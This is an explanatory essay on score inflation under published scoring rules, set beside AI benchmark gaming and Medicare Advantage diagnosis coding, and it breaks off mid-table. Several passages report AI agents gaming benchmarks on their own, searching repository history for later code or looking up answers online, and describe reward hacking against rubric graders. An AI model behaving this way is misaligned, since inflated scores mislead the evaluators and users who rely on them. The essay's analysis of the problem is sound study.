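# How published scoring rules are gamed in AI evaluation

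## What a published scoring rule is and how a score can rise

AI companies and research teams show what their systems can do mainly by reporting scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. Many benchmarks are public, including the marking code, so a team can read the test before training the model whose score it will report. OpenAI released one such benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024, and scores on it became a standard figure in announcements of leading models. It contains 500 programming problems. For each one, the model receives a bug report from an open-source Python project, along with the code as it stood before the bug was fixed, and has to write the fix. A program then runs a set of tests on the result, and the model passes only if every test passes. The model cannot see those tests while it works, but its developer can, because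 the bug reports, tests and human-written fixes are all on the open internet.

A developer can use that knowledge in very different ways. It might notice that its last model struggled to navigate large code bases, and train the next one to do this better. It might train the model heavily on the 12 projects the problems come from. Or it might train on the human fixes themselves, perhaps unintentionally, since they are among the web pages and code that developers collect in bulk. Any of these can raise the score, and readers can't tell from the published percentage which one the developer did.

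By early 2026, answers to SWE-bench Verified problems had entered training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which one model questioned three others, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the task for at least some problems. In another case, a model working on a problem recalled from a project's release notes a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem statement never mentioned. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it, and stopped reporting the score.

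### Features, weights and what the developer can read

A scoring rule is the procedure that turns observed features of a system into a score. A feature is one item that the rule counts, such as a test question answered or a diagnosis recorded, and its weight is the amount it adds to or subtracts from the score. The developer is the company or team whose system gets the score. The evaluator sets the rule and issues the score. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it scores its own models on its own benchmark.

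On SWE-bench Verified every solved problem counts the same. Other rules are more elaborate. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations, attaches to each conversation a list of criteria written by physicians, and a language model judges which of them an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a general formula for scores of this kind:

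$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Faults have negative weights, and an answer earns those points by avoiding the fault. Suppose the weights are 5 for naming the right drug, 3 for stating the dose, and −2 for repeating an outdated warning. An answer that names the right drug, omits the dose, and doesn't repeat the warning scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7.

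The choice of weights can matter as much as the choice of features. Some versions of HealthBench scoring subtract points for long answers. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, gives the adjusted score as $s - c(\ell - 2000)$, where $s$ is the score on the criteria and $\ell$ is the length in characters. On HealthBench Professional, a set of clinicians' questions, $c$ is 2.94 × 10⁻⁵, so each additional 1,000 characters lowers the score by about 3 points out of 100. On HealthBench Hard, the report uses a weight more than twice as large. KMed-31B's answers there average about 4,100 characters, so it loses about 16 points for length.

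Rankings also depend on the scoring rule. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen and Sun (2026) compared eight systems that appear on two benchmarks for making programs run faster. The two official rankings disagreed on 9 of the 28 possible pairs. Under one of the rules, the ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight, so a developer who has read that rule knows to work on those tasks first.

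A scoring rule is publicly legible if the developer can read its features and weights in advance. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, divides a benchmark into design and content. The design is the quality the benchmark should measure and the evidence that it does so. The content is the questions, the answer key and the method of adding up the score. An evaluator can publish only part of the content, such as the weights, and keep the questions secret. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote between two models' answers, has a public formula, but no developer knows what the next user will ask. The College Board explains in detail what its SAT admissions test measures but keeps the live questions secret. On SWE-bench Verified, the quality being measured, the questions and the weights are all public.

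A test can be gamed even when its scoring rule is not fully public. The testing researcher Daniel Koretz argued in Education Week (2008) that inflating scores requires only some predictability in a test's content, format, style or scoring. A rule that anyone can read is the extreme case, because the developer does not have to guess any of it.

### The ways a score can rise

This problem arose in school testing decades before it arose in AI. In *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) proposed sorting forms of test preparation by how they affect the validity of score gains. A similar sorting works for AI systems and for private insurers in Medicare, the US public health program mainly for older people. Medicare pays these insurers more for patients with higher risk scores, which are cost predictions based partly on recorded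 diagnoses.

| How the score rises | AI example | Insurance example |
|---|---|---|
| Real change in the quality of interest | The model gets better at fixing bugs, including in projects that no benchmark uses | The patients become sicker and will cost more to treat |
| Fuller display of what was already there | The model gets more time per task and finishes work it could already do | Doctors write down conditions that patients had all along |
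| Preparation useful only for the test | The developer drills the model on the benchmark's own projects | Of several codes that fit a patient, the clinic picks the one that pays most |
| False or exploited answers | The model looks up the published fix | The insurer submits a diagnosis that the patient does not have |
| Choosing what to submit | The developer tests ten versions and reports the best | The insurer designs benefits that appeal to patients who cost less than their scores predict |

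A model's score can rise substantially when it shows more of the ability it already has. *Benchmarks as Software* audits Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work for AI agents. It found that one change of harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, lowered an OpenAI model's score by up to 29.9 percentage points. A larger budget per task closed the gap, so the model had the ability but had been running out of time.

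Preparation for the test is harder to recognise, because it often resembles good work. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a medical system that their company, TietAI, tuned for HealthBench Professional. Knowing the length penalty, they capped the body of each answer at 3,000 characters. The average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the score rose from 0.617 to 0.627. Under the published formula, that cut alone should add about 0.047. If TietAI's figures apply the formula as written, the answers must have lost about 0.036 on the physicians' criteria. The rise of 0.01 is also well within the statistical noise that Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimate. Clinicians may well prefer the shorter answers, and the penalty is based on that assumption, but the score can't be used to test it. The same difficulty arises in programming, where *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization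 Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) warns that academic teams, who often have the resources to run only a few benchmarks, may mistake a gain on one of them for a general improvement.

Models can exploit a scoring rule without any human dishonesty. In late 2025 NIST, the US government's standards institute, collected cases in which models had found the loophole on their own. Agents working on SWE-bench Verified searched the project's history for later versions of the code. Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked a site that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

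The insurance example fits selection less closely. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a yearly report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, finds that patients whose risk scores overpredict their spending join private plans more often than others do. Plan design may be one reason. Patients' own habits may be another, and they could produce this pattern even if every recorded diagnosis is true and the insurer has done nothing.

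### Which of these are gaming

Gaming means raising a score for the rewards it brings, without improving the quality the evaluator wants to measure. A score can also rise because the model has really improved, as the evaluator hoped, or because the test lets it show more of what it can already do. The latter is usually legitimate too, since a test that cuts a model off halfway understates its ability, but a comparison between two developers is unfair if only one had the larger budget. Submitting an answer one knows to be false is gaming by any definition.

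Whether preparation or selection is misleading depends largely on what the developer reports. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained models on 4,000 of HealthBench's 5,000 public conversations and tested them on the other 1,000. It disclosed the split, and this is ordinary research practice. A company that trained on the same 4,000 and advertised its score on all 5,000 would be misleading its customers.

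Evaluators can rarely see a developer's intent, so it is hard to use intent to decide what counts as gaming. The team that runs Terminal-Bench found that one company had changed the time limits in its submission, and the company replied that it had not known this was cheating. Another company had uploaded the test files along with its agent, and said this was an accident left over from moving code. Both may have been telling the truth. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), though severe on developers, concedes that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, applies the economic idea of hidden action to teachers, who can coach pupils for a test in ways that nobody outside the classroom can easily monitor.

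NIST holds that the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. This standard is more workable because evaluators know their own intent and do not have to guess at anyone else's.

### Score inflation as a difference from a counterfactual

Score inflation is the part of a score that would be absent if the developer gained nothing by scoring well, and that reflects no gain in the quality of interest. The definition compares the actual score with a counterfactual one, the score the same system would have had with nothing to gain. Incentives also make people do real work, and that work has to come out of the difference:

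$$\text{inflation} = S_{\text{actual}} - S_{\text{nothing to gain}} - G$$

where $G$ is the number of points that come from real improvement caused by the incentive. If a model scores 80, would have scored 65 with nothing at stake, and owes 5 of the extra points to better programming, inflation is 10 points. Where developers gain from a low score, as they may when a high one would bring restrictions, the distortion runs downward.

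Taken strictly, the definition excludes answers that a model picked up from the web by accident, because it would have picked them up even if nothing depended on its score. Most measurements cannot separate these answers from the cases the definition covers. Medicare data have the same limit. MedPAC defines coding intensity as the amount by which patients' risk scores under private insurers exceed the scores the same patients would have in traditional Medicare. The figure includes the effects of thorough record-keeping as well as fraud, and MedPAC says the available data are often not enough to separate the causes.

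Evaluators cannot observe the counterfactual score, so they estimate it. One method is to write new questions that are statistically indistinguishable from the public ones and see how far the score drops. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a 2024 study that used this method and found scores inflated by up to 16 percentage points for some models. The method detects memorization of particular questions, but it can miss preparation for the type of question, because that raises the score on both public and new questions.

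### What a rising score proves

A rise in published scores can hide a decline on another test of the same subject. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) gives an early example from third-graders in a large, poor urban district in the United States, which had switched from one commercial test to another after 1986. In mathematics, the typical school's result fell from a grade equivalent of 4.25 to 3.7 when the new test arrived, then rose to about 4.3 by 1990. (A grade equivalent of 3.7 is the national midpoint for that age and season.) The published results therefore looked like a recovery. But when the researchers gave the old test again, to 840 pupils in 36 schools, the typical school scored 3.83, about four school months lower than in 1986. The schools' ethnic make-up had barely changed on average, so it could not explain the overall decline.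 In reading, results on the old test fell about as far, but results on the new one had hardly risen.

The researchers also gave some pupils a second version of the current test, with different questions of the same kind. In mathematics, those pupils scored 4.8, against 4.9 on the official version. Practice may have helped them a little, since they took the second version later. A check using new questions of the same kind would have found almost nothing wrong, even though the district's results on an older test of the same subject were much worse.

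Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A feature that usually accompanies quality may stop doing so when people work on the feature itself. Mahmoud and colleagues produced this effect on purpose by training a small language model to satisfy weighted medical criteria. Three leading models then compared its answers with those of the untrained original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging overall quality without them. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the criteria went to things an answer should contain, and very little to things it should avoid. Because all the judges were language models, the result doesn't show what physicians would have preferred.

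Defects in a test can also change a score. On SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified, leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass, while others had hidden tests that required details missing from the instructions. Fixing defects can change scores too. When auditors corrected 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, agents' scores rose by up to 12 points, though their ranking hardly changed.

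A rising score is not by itself evidence of gaming. Neal reviewed many studies of school accountability and found that results typically rise on the test that carries consequences and rise much less, or not at all, on other tests of the same subject. He adds that this is not definitive proof of inflation, because two tests never cover identical content. For AI, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated ability on benchmarks that developers probably optimize for with their estimated ability on benchmarks that developers probably don't. The difference was small and not statistically significant, but such a comparison would not detect inflation that both groups of benchmarks share.

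## Why developers put effort into the features that count

Economists studied the choice between improving quality and improving a score long before AI benchmarks existed, mostly in research on pay. They describe a principal, such as an employer, who wants an agent, such as an employee, to do work that the principal cannot fully observe. The principal pays for something measurable, and the agent decides how to divide the effort. An evaluator and a developer have a similar relationship, but the evaluator rarely pays anything, and the reward for a high score usually comes from customers and investors.

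### Paying for only some of the work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect creative thinking and writing and drill the basic skills that the tests covered. Earlier economic theory treated a job as a single task, so it could represent only the supporters' view. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker has several tasks, and paying for one can raise total effort but also draw effort away from the others.

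They derived how strongly a school should reward test results when it cannot measure the rest of the teaching. The best payment reflects the value of the basic skills it adds minus the value of the other teaching it crowds out, and it is lower if scores are noisy and teachers dislike risk. When the two kinds of teaching compete closely for the same hours, the best payment can be zero, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. When doing one makes the other easier, the school should pay more.

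They get an equally stark result for a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can check whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure care, and a job done without care is worth nothing. For a flat fee, the builder will work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how they are divided between speed and care, so the homeowner can ask for both. If the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, the builder puts every hour into speed and the job becomes worthless. The homeowner should therefore pay the flat fee, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

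Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains as evidence. Franchise owners keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure. A franchise owner has a stake in that value and therefore a reason to protect it. Other explanations could also fit this pattern.

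Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, examined contracts that pay for something other than what the principal wants. Such contracts generally fail to produce the ideal effort even when the agent is indifferent to risk, so noise in the measure can't be the whole problem. How well they work depends on the relation between the measure and the goal. For example, an exam marked without error can still reward the wrong kind of study. If the actions that raise the measure do little for the goal, the principal should tie less pay to the measure. *Incentives in Organizations*, a survey of the field, describes such studies as models in which firms get what they pay for.

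### A worked example

The following example puts these ideas into numbers. It is an illustration, and the numbers do not describe any real developer. A developer can do real work, $r$, which improves its AI system, and test-only preparation, $t$, which does not. The score and the true value are

$$S = r + kt, \qquad V = r.$$

Here $k$ is the ease of preparation: the number of points that one unit of it adds, when one unit of real work adds one point. The developer earns $w$ for every point of score. Each kind of effort becomes more expensive the more of it the developer already does, with a total cost of $(r^2+t^2)/2$. The developer therefore maximizes

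$$w(r+kt) - \frac{r^2+t^2}{2}.$$

It keeps adding effort until one more unit costs as much as it earns. Another unit of real work costs $r$ and earns $w$, while another unit of preparation costs $t$ and earns $kw$. So

$$r = w, \qquad t = kw, \qquad S = w + k^2w.$$

With nothing to gain, this developer would do nothing and score zero. Real work accounts for $w$ points of the actual score, and the other $k^2w$ points are inflation. Inflation's share of the score is

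$$\frac{k^2w}{w+k^2w} = \frac{k^2}{1+k^2}.$$

At $k = 0.5$ the share is 20%, and at $k = 2$ it is 80%. The developer does some preparation even at $k = 0.5$, when real work is twice as productive, because the first units of preparation require almost no resources.

The formula for the share does not include the reward $w$. If the reward doubles, real work and preparation both double, and the score stays inflated by the same percentage. Raising the stakes of a benchmark can therefore produce more real progress and more inflated points at once, so both sides in the dispute over teachers' pay could have been right.

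Plotting the same result on a graph, with real work on one axis and preparation on the other, makes Baker's point easier to see. True value rises fastest along the real-work axis, while the score rises fastest in a direction tilted towards preparation. The angle between these directions is about 27 degrees at $k = 0.5$ and 63 degrees at $k = 2$. Inflation's share is the square of the sine of that angle.

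If the evaluator could set the reward $w$ to maximize true value minus the developer's costs, the best choice would be $w = 1/(1+k^2)$, which is 0.8 at $k = 0.5$ but only 0.2 at $k = 2$. At $k = 2$, any reward above 0.4 makes the developer spend more than the improvement is worth. AI evaluators can rarely set the reward, however. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) note in *Leaderboard Incentives* that a benchmark's designer can't directly control the attention and users that a high rank brings.

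Developers who differ in $k$ can also be ranked in the wrong order. In the table, developer A gains twice as much as developer B from each point, perhaps because A has more customers to win, but B has found an easier way to prepare.

| | Reward per point, $w$ | Ease of preparation, $k$ | Real work (true value) | Preparation | Score | Inflation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 20% |
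| Developer B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 80% |

Developer A's system is twice as good as developer B's but gets half the score. Taking the same percentage off both scores would leave B ahead. To rank them correctly, the evaluator would need to know roughly how easily each developer can prepare.

### When the two efforts compete

The example has so far assumed that preparation does not raise the cost of real work, but in practice both may need the same engineers and computing time. Holmstrom and Milgrom represent this by making cost depend only on total effort, so in the example it becomes $(r+t)^2/2$. The developer then puts all its effort into whichever activity earns more per unit, which is real work if $k$ is below 1 and preparation if $k$ is above 1.

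A larger reward can do harm. Suppose real quality also earns the developer $b$ per unit apart from any score, because satisfied customers stay. A unit of real work then earns $w + b$, and a unit of preparation earns $kw$. With $k = 2$ and $b = 1$, preparation earns more once the reward $w$ exceeds 1. At a reward of 0.5, the developer does 1.5 units of real work and no preparation. At 1.2, it does 2.4 units of preparation and no real work, although its score is higher.

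The sudden switch comes from the assumption that the two efforts draw on exactly the same resources. If they share only some, the shift is gradual, and if they share few, real work may not fall at all. It therefore matters how much a developer's benchmark team takes from the rest of its research, but outsiders can rarely observe this.

### Competing for rank

Leaderboards often reward developers more for their rank than for their score. Chen and colleagues model developers whose systems differ in underlying capability, who can each invest in extra training aimed at the benchmark, and who gain only by overtaking another developer. They prove that under current benchmarks there is generally no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever efforts the developers choose, at least one would do better by changing its own.

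This could happen with two developers. The one slightly behind trains just enough to get ahead, and the other responds. Eventually one finds the race too expensive and stops. The other can then save money by cutting back, which gives the first a reason to start again.

More reassuringly, Chen and colleagues also prove that if a stable outcome exists, the ranking follows underlying capability. But they assume that preparation takes every developer the same effort, and developers A and B above swapped places partly because it took one of them more effort than the other. They propose that the evaluator give every system the same benchmark-specific training before testing it, which uses up the easy gains. In their case study, after 3,000 steps of such training, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking.

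*Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French language models, includes a simpler game. Each developer chooses how much benchmark data to put into training, and gains by using more than its competitors do on average. Because the competitors' average is only subtracted from the gain, a developer's best choice is the same whatever the others do. If all of them use the same amount, the gains cancel out, but each still faces the drawbacks, which may include a loss of general ability in its model and a penalty if someone detects the practice. A developer that abstained alone would rank below the rest.

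### Anticipating the response to a known rule

The computer science paper *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models rules that accept or reject people as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule, and a Contestant, who can change some features before the Jury applies it. The Contestant makes a change if acceptance is worth more than the money or effort the change takes. The paper's example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number correlates with success at school. Parents who know this can fill an attic with unread books to improve their child's chance of admission.

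The Jury can plan for this response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and that any family would buy up to 49 extra books to get a place, but not 50. If the school sets the bar at 150, the families that reach it are exactly those that started with more than 100. The school admits the children it wanted, but a family with 120 books has to buy 30 useless ones to get a place it already deserved.

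Hardt and colleagues prove that rules of this kind can come close to the best possible accuracy for a broad class of costs. This class includes cases where each state has a price, such as the price of owning a given number of books, and the Contestant pays the difference between the old state and the new one. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. They also tested the method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was quite inaccurate.

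An evaluator of AI systems could likewise raise a benchmark's passing score from 80% to 90%. This works only if the evaluator knows roughly how far developers can move their scores. A higher passing score also wouldn't correct the ranking of developers A and B, since the weaker system has the higher score.

### When a known rule brings real improvement

Hardt and colleagues judge the school's rule by the features that families started with, so even a family that bought books and then read them would count as gaming it. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan object to treating all such effort as gaming and ask when a published rule can lead people to make the effort the evaluator wants.

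In their main example, a teacher grades a class on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test mark, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework mark. If only the test counts, an hour of cheating earns 3 points and an hour of studying earns 2. If the two marks are added together, an hour of studying earns 4 points and an hour of cheating or copying earns 3. As long as marks rise in proportion to effort, studying is the best choice whenever the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

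Whether a grading scheme can get the student to study depends on whether something else would raise both marks as much in less time. Matching an hour of studying would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total, so the student has no reason to switch. If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each mark, 40 minutes of cheating and copying combined would match it, and the student would never study under any grading scheme that rewards higher marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when no quicker substitute exists, some weighted sum of the features will induce the desired effort. When one does exist, a more complicated formula won't help.

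Their result gives evaluators a reason to use several tests, and the worked example shows how much this might gain them. Suppose the score is the average of $n$ benchmarks, that real work raises all of them, and that each needs its own preparation, with its own separate cost. Inflation's share becomes

$$\frac{k^2/n}{1+k^2/n}.$$

At $k = 2$, the share falls from 80% with one benchmark to 50% with four and 20% with sixteen. If the same preparation raises scores on all of them, the share stays at 80% however many the evaluator adds. The number of benchmarks therefore matters less than whether preparing for one also prepares for the others. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) applies a related idea to collections of test datasets, treating the datasets as voters in an election and computing the smallest fraction of them that a developer must train on to reach first place.

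This analysis assumes that the evaluator knows how much each action changes each feature. If students discover a way to get the test and homework answers at once, the old weights stop working. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to pass-fail rules, more general costs, and people who do not fully understand the rule.

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework to the weights of benchmark questions. For a single question, they find that the best weight is

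$$\text{social value} \times \frac{\text{improvability}}{\text{improvability} + \text{risk aversion} \times \text{noise}},$$

where improvability is how far a given amount of spending moves the score. Questions on which progress is cheap should therefore count for more, which seems to contradict the worked example, where features that are easy to move are the most inflated. The two differ in what they take a higher score to mean. Haupt and colleagues treat better performance on a question as valuable in itself, so cheap progress is a bargain. In the worked example, some of the cheap progress is worth nothing. An evaluator who can't tell these cases apart could follow the formula and put the most weight on the questions that are easiest to game.

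Haupt and colleagues also estimated improvability for a collection of public test questions, using a family of small open models. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, was the cheapest way to improve about half of the questions. Reinforcement learning was cheapest for a third, and more general pretraining for 14%. They conclude that giving every question the same weight would steer companies towards what fine-tuning can improve. An apparently neutral average can therefore favour one kind of work, though this need not be gaming, since fine-tuning can teach useful skills.

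### The case for public targets

Truong and colleagues want evaluators to keep test questions secret, but they credit public benchmarks with coordinating research across the field. They cite the rapid progress on GLUE, a public set of language tasks that developers saturated within a year of its launch. Chen and colleagues give an older example, ImageNet, an image-recognition contest that sped up the adoption of deep learning. Systems that ranked higher on ImageNet also tended to rank higher on other image sets, so developers' efforts to raise their ImageNet scores brought improvements that carried over.

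ImageNet is weaker evidence about today's language benchmarks than it looks, because traditional contests gave every entrant the same training data. Many language benchmarks supply only the test and let developers choose the training data. This gives developers many more ways to prepare, so $k$ in the terms of the worked example has probably risen.

Public targets might also lead every developer to build the same thing. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, show that this can happen in theory even when developers have very different strengths, because the same weights reward all of them. In one of their examples, two developers with quite different methods end up with almost identical ability profiles. But data from the leaderboard LM Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many models, suggest a better outcome.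 Developers improved most in the categories where they trailed their competitors while keeping their particular strengths, and usage spread across more developers. The improvements were measured by the leaderboard's own ratings, so it is unclear how much of the catching up was real.

Preparing for a test can also be a form of learning. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote Koretz's list of seven kinds of test preparation: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Koretz notes that supporters of high-stakes tests want the first three. Some of the others may also have value. A developer who trains a model on the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified is preparing for the test, but people who use those projects may benefit from that training.

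The worked example can allow for this. If each unit of preparation adds $h$ to true value, inflation's share falls to

$$\frac{k(k-h)}{1+k^2}.$$

At $k = 2$ and $h = 1$, the inflation is 40%, but an evaluator who treated all preparation as worthless would report 80%. To estimate $h$, the evaluator needs to measure the quality in some other way, which is usually what was too difficult to do in the first place.

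### Testable predictions

Score inflation should grow with the stakes. Truong and colleagues mention that a company at the top of a leaderboard can gain attention and investment, and that a poor grade on a safety benchmark can bring penalties. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* cites evidence that leaderboard rank is correlated with commercial adoption. In the simplest version of the worked example, a larger reward adds inflated points without changing their share of the score. Their share grows with the reward if developers also have other reasons to improve quality, or if improving quality and inflating the score compete for resources. *Gaperon*'s game adds a fixed cost to start inflating the score, so developers might not do it at all until the stakes pass some level and then do a great deal of it. If a score became much more valuable to developers and the gap between it and an independent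 measure of the same quality did not widen, that would count against the theory.

Scores should be most inflated on features that developers can easily change without improving quality. Evaluators could check this within a single benchmark by estimating how much effort it takes to improve on each question, as Haupt and colleagues do, and then seeing whether the easiest questions to improve on show the largest gains on the published test and the smallest on an independent test of the same skill. If the gains are equally large on both tests, the easy progress was probably real. Developers with the best tools for preparation should show the widest gaps between gains on the two tests.

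Scores should also be more inflated where developers run the test themselves or choose which results to publish than where an outsider does both, even if the developers do nothing to prepare their models for the test. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), only a few favoured companies could test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and pick the best result. If ten versions are equally good and their scores vary only by chance, following a normal distribution, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Testing this fairly would require comparing developers with similar stakes, who may be hard to find if the companies with the most to gain also have the most control.

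## How Medicare's published diagnosis weights raised recorded illness

Private health insurers in the United States have worked under a published scoring rule since 2004. Every point is worth a known sum of money, and the insurers gather much of the evidence for the score themselves. Economists can estimate score inflation here much better than for AI systems because they can compare the insurers' patients with millions of similar patients outside the private plans, whose doctors gain little from the same points.

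Medicare covers people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, who choose between two arrangements. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, mostly for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed amount per member, and the insurer pays for the care. Medicare Advantage plans limit the choice of doctors and often require approval before treatment, but they cap patients' costs and usually add benefits such as dental care. MedPAC counts 34.9 million people in these plans in 2025, 55% of those eligible, and projects that Medicare will pay the plans $615 billion in 2026.

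If Medicare paid insurers the same amount for every member, they would profit from healthy people and lose money on sick people, which would give them a reason to design plans that sick people avoid. Medicare therefore ties each payment to the member's risk score, which depends on diagnoses that insurers report.

### The payment formula

The agency that runs Medicare, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), publishes a weight for each group of related diagnoses. The payment for a patient is

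$$\text{payment} = \text{base rate} \times \Big(d + \sum_k w_k x_k\Big).$$

The part in brackets is the risk score. Here $d$ is a weight for age, sex and similar facts, $w_k$ is the published weight of diagnosis group $k$, and $x_k$ is 1 if the patient has a recorded diagnosis in that group and 0 otherwise. The average patient in traditional Medicare has a score of 1. The base rate depends on the insurer's bid and on a local ceiling tied to traditional Medicare's spending.

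Suppose the base rate is $1,000 a month and a diagnosis has a weight of 0.3. Recording the diagnosis adds $300 a month, or $3,600 a year, whether or not the patient needs treatment for it that year.

CMS estimates the weights from the spending of patients in traditional Medicare, so each weight is roughly the average extra cost of a patient with that diagnosis. One year's diagnoses set the next year's payment, so an insurer has to report a lifelong condition every year to keep being paid for it. Some conditions have several grades; chronic kidney disease has four, and only the most severe one on record counts. A diagnosis must come from a visit with a health professional, in person or by video, and the medical record must support it. In a 2004 paper that MedPAC quotes, the formula's designers wanted categories specific enough "to minimize opportunities for gaming or discretionary coding".

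*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, applies the 2026 weights to the case of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. His plan receives $12,000 a year for an average patient.

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Man aged 70 to 74 | 0.396 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 0.166 |
| Heart failure | 0.360 |
| Extra for having both conditions | 0.112 |
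| **Total** | **1.034** |
| Morbid obesity, if the insurer finds it in his records | 0.186 |

(KFF prints 0.336 for heart failure, but its total is correct only with 0.360.) After two adjustments that CMS applies to every private plan, including a 5.9% cut for expected inflation, the insurer receives $10,943 for the year. If it also reports morbid obesity, it receives $12,911, or 18% more, even though the man's health is the same in both cases.

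### How insurers add diagnoses

Doctors in traditional Medicare need to record only the diagnoses that justify the service they bill for. Outside hospitals, Medicare generally pays them by procedure, so recording an extra diagnosis earns them nothing. Private insurers have several ways to get more diagnoses recorded.

Insurers can record more diagnoses through health risk assessments, questionnaires that a nurse or doctor may go through with a patient during a home visit. Insurers often offer patients rewards for completing one. Any condition it turns up can count towards payment, even if nobody treats it that year. In *Upcoding* (2015), the health economists Geruso and Layton quote a notice in which CMS complained that outside vendors typically send the staff for home visits and that the visits serve mainly to collect diagnoses. They also describe insurers that notice when a patient with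 a known chronic condition hasn't seen a doctor all year, and send someone to the house before the diagnosis lapses.

Insurers also add diagnoses through chart reviews, in which the insurer or a contractor, sometimes using AI tools, searches a patient's medical records for conditions that the doctor's bills left out. The doctor and patient may never hear about the result. In principle, a review can also remove mistaken diagnoses, but *Comments on the CY 2027 Medicare Advantage Advance Rate Notice* (2026), from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that campaigns for lower payments to insurers, cites research in which 97% of chart reviews added diagnoses.

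Some of the added diagnoses are "unlinked", meaning that the insurer does not tie them to any recorded visit. Jacobs (2024, Health Affairs, cited in Fiedler 2026) estimated that unlinked chart reviews raised private insurers' average risk score by 1.8% as of 2021. KFF found that they supplied a third of the diagnoses that chart reviews added in 2022. CMS has adopted a rule against unlinked diagnoses for 2027, but it does not cover the other two thirds, which were linked to a visit. Insurers may also respond to the rule by finding visits to link. Chart reviews raised payments for about one in six private-plan members. According to Arnold Ventures, MedPAC attributes about half of all coding intensity to chart reviews and health risk assessments together.

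Some insurers also influence doctors through contracts that pay medical groups partly according to their patients' risk scores. Insurers and medical groups told Geruso and Layton that managers then press doctors whose patients have low scores to catch up with their colleagues.

### Telling sicker patients from fuller records

Comparing average scores between private insurers and traditional Medicare can't show whether the insurers inflate them, because the patients may differ in health. Private insurers may report higher scores because their patients are sicker. They reported lower scores on average in the late 2000s, but they may still have been inflating the scores of unusually healthy people. Geruso and Layton instead looked at everyone in a county together, across both groups.

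An invented county has 1,000 Medicare patients, 200 of them in private plans. Then 100 more switch from traditional Medicare to private plans, and nobody's health changes. The patients who switch, with scores of 0.9, are a little healthier than the average patient in traditional Medicare but less healthy than those already in private plans.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in private plans | 200 | 300 |
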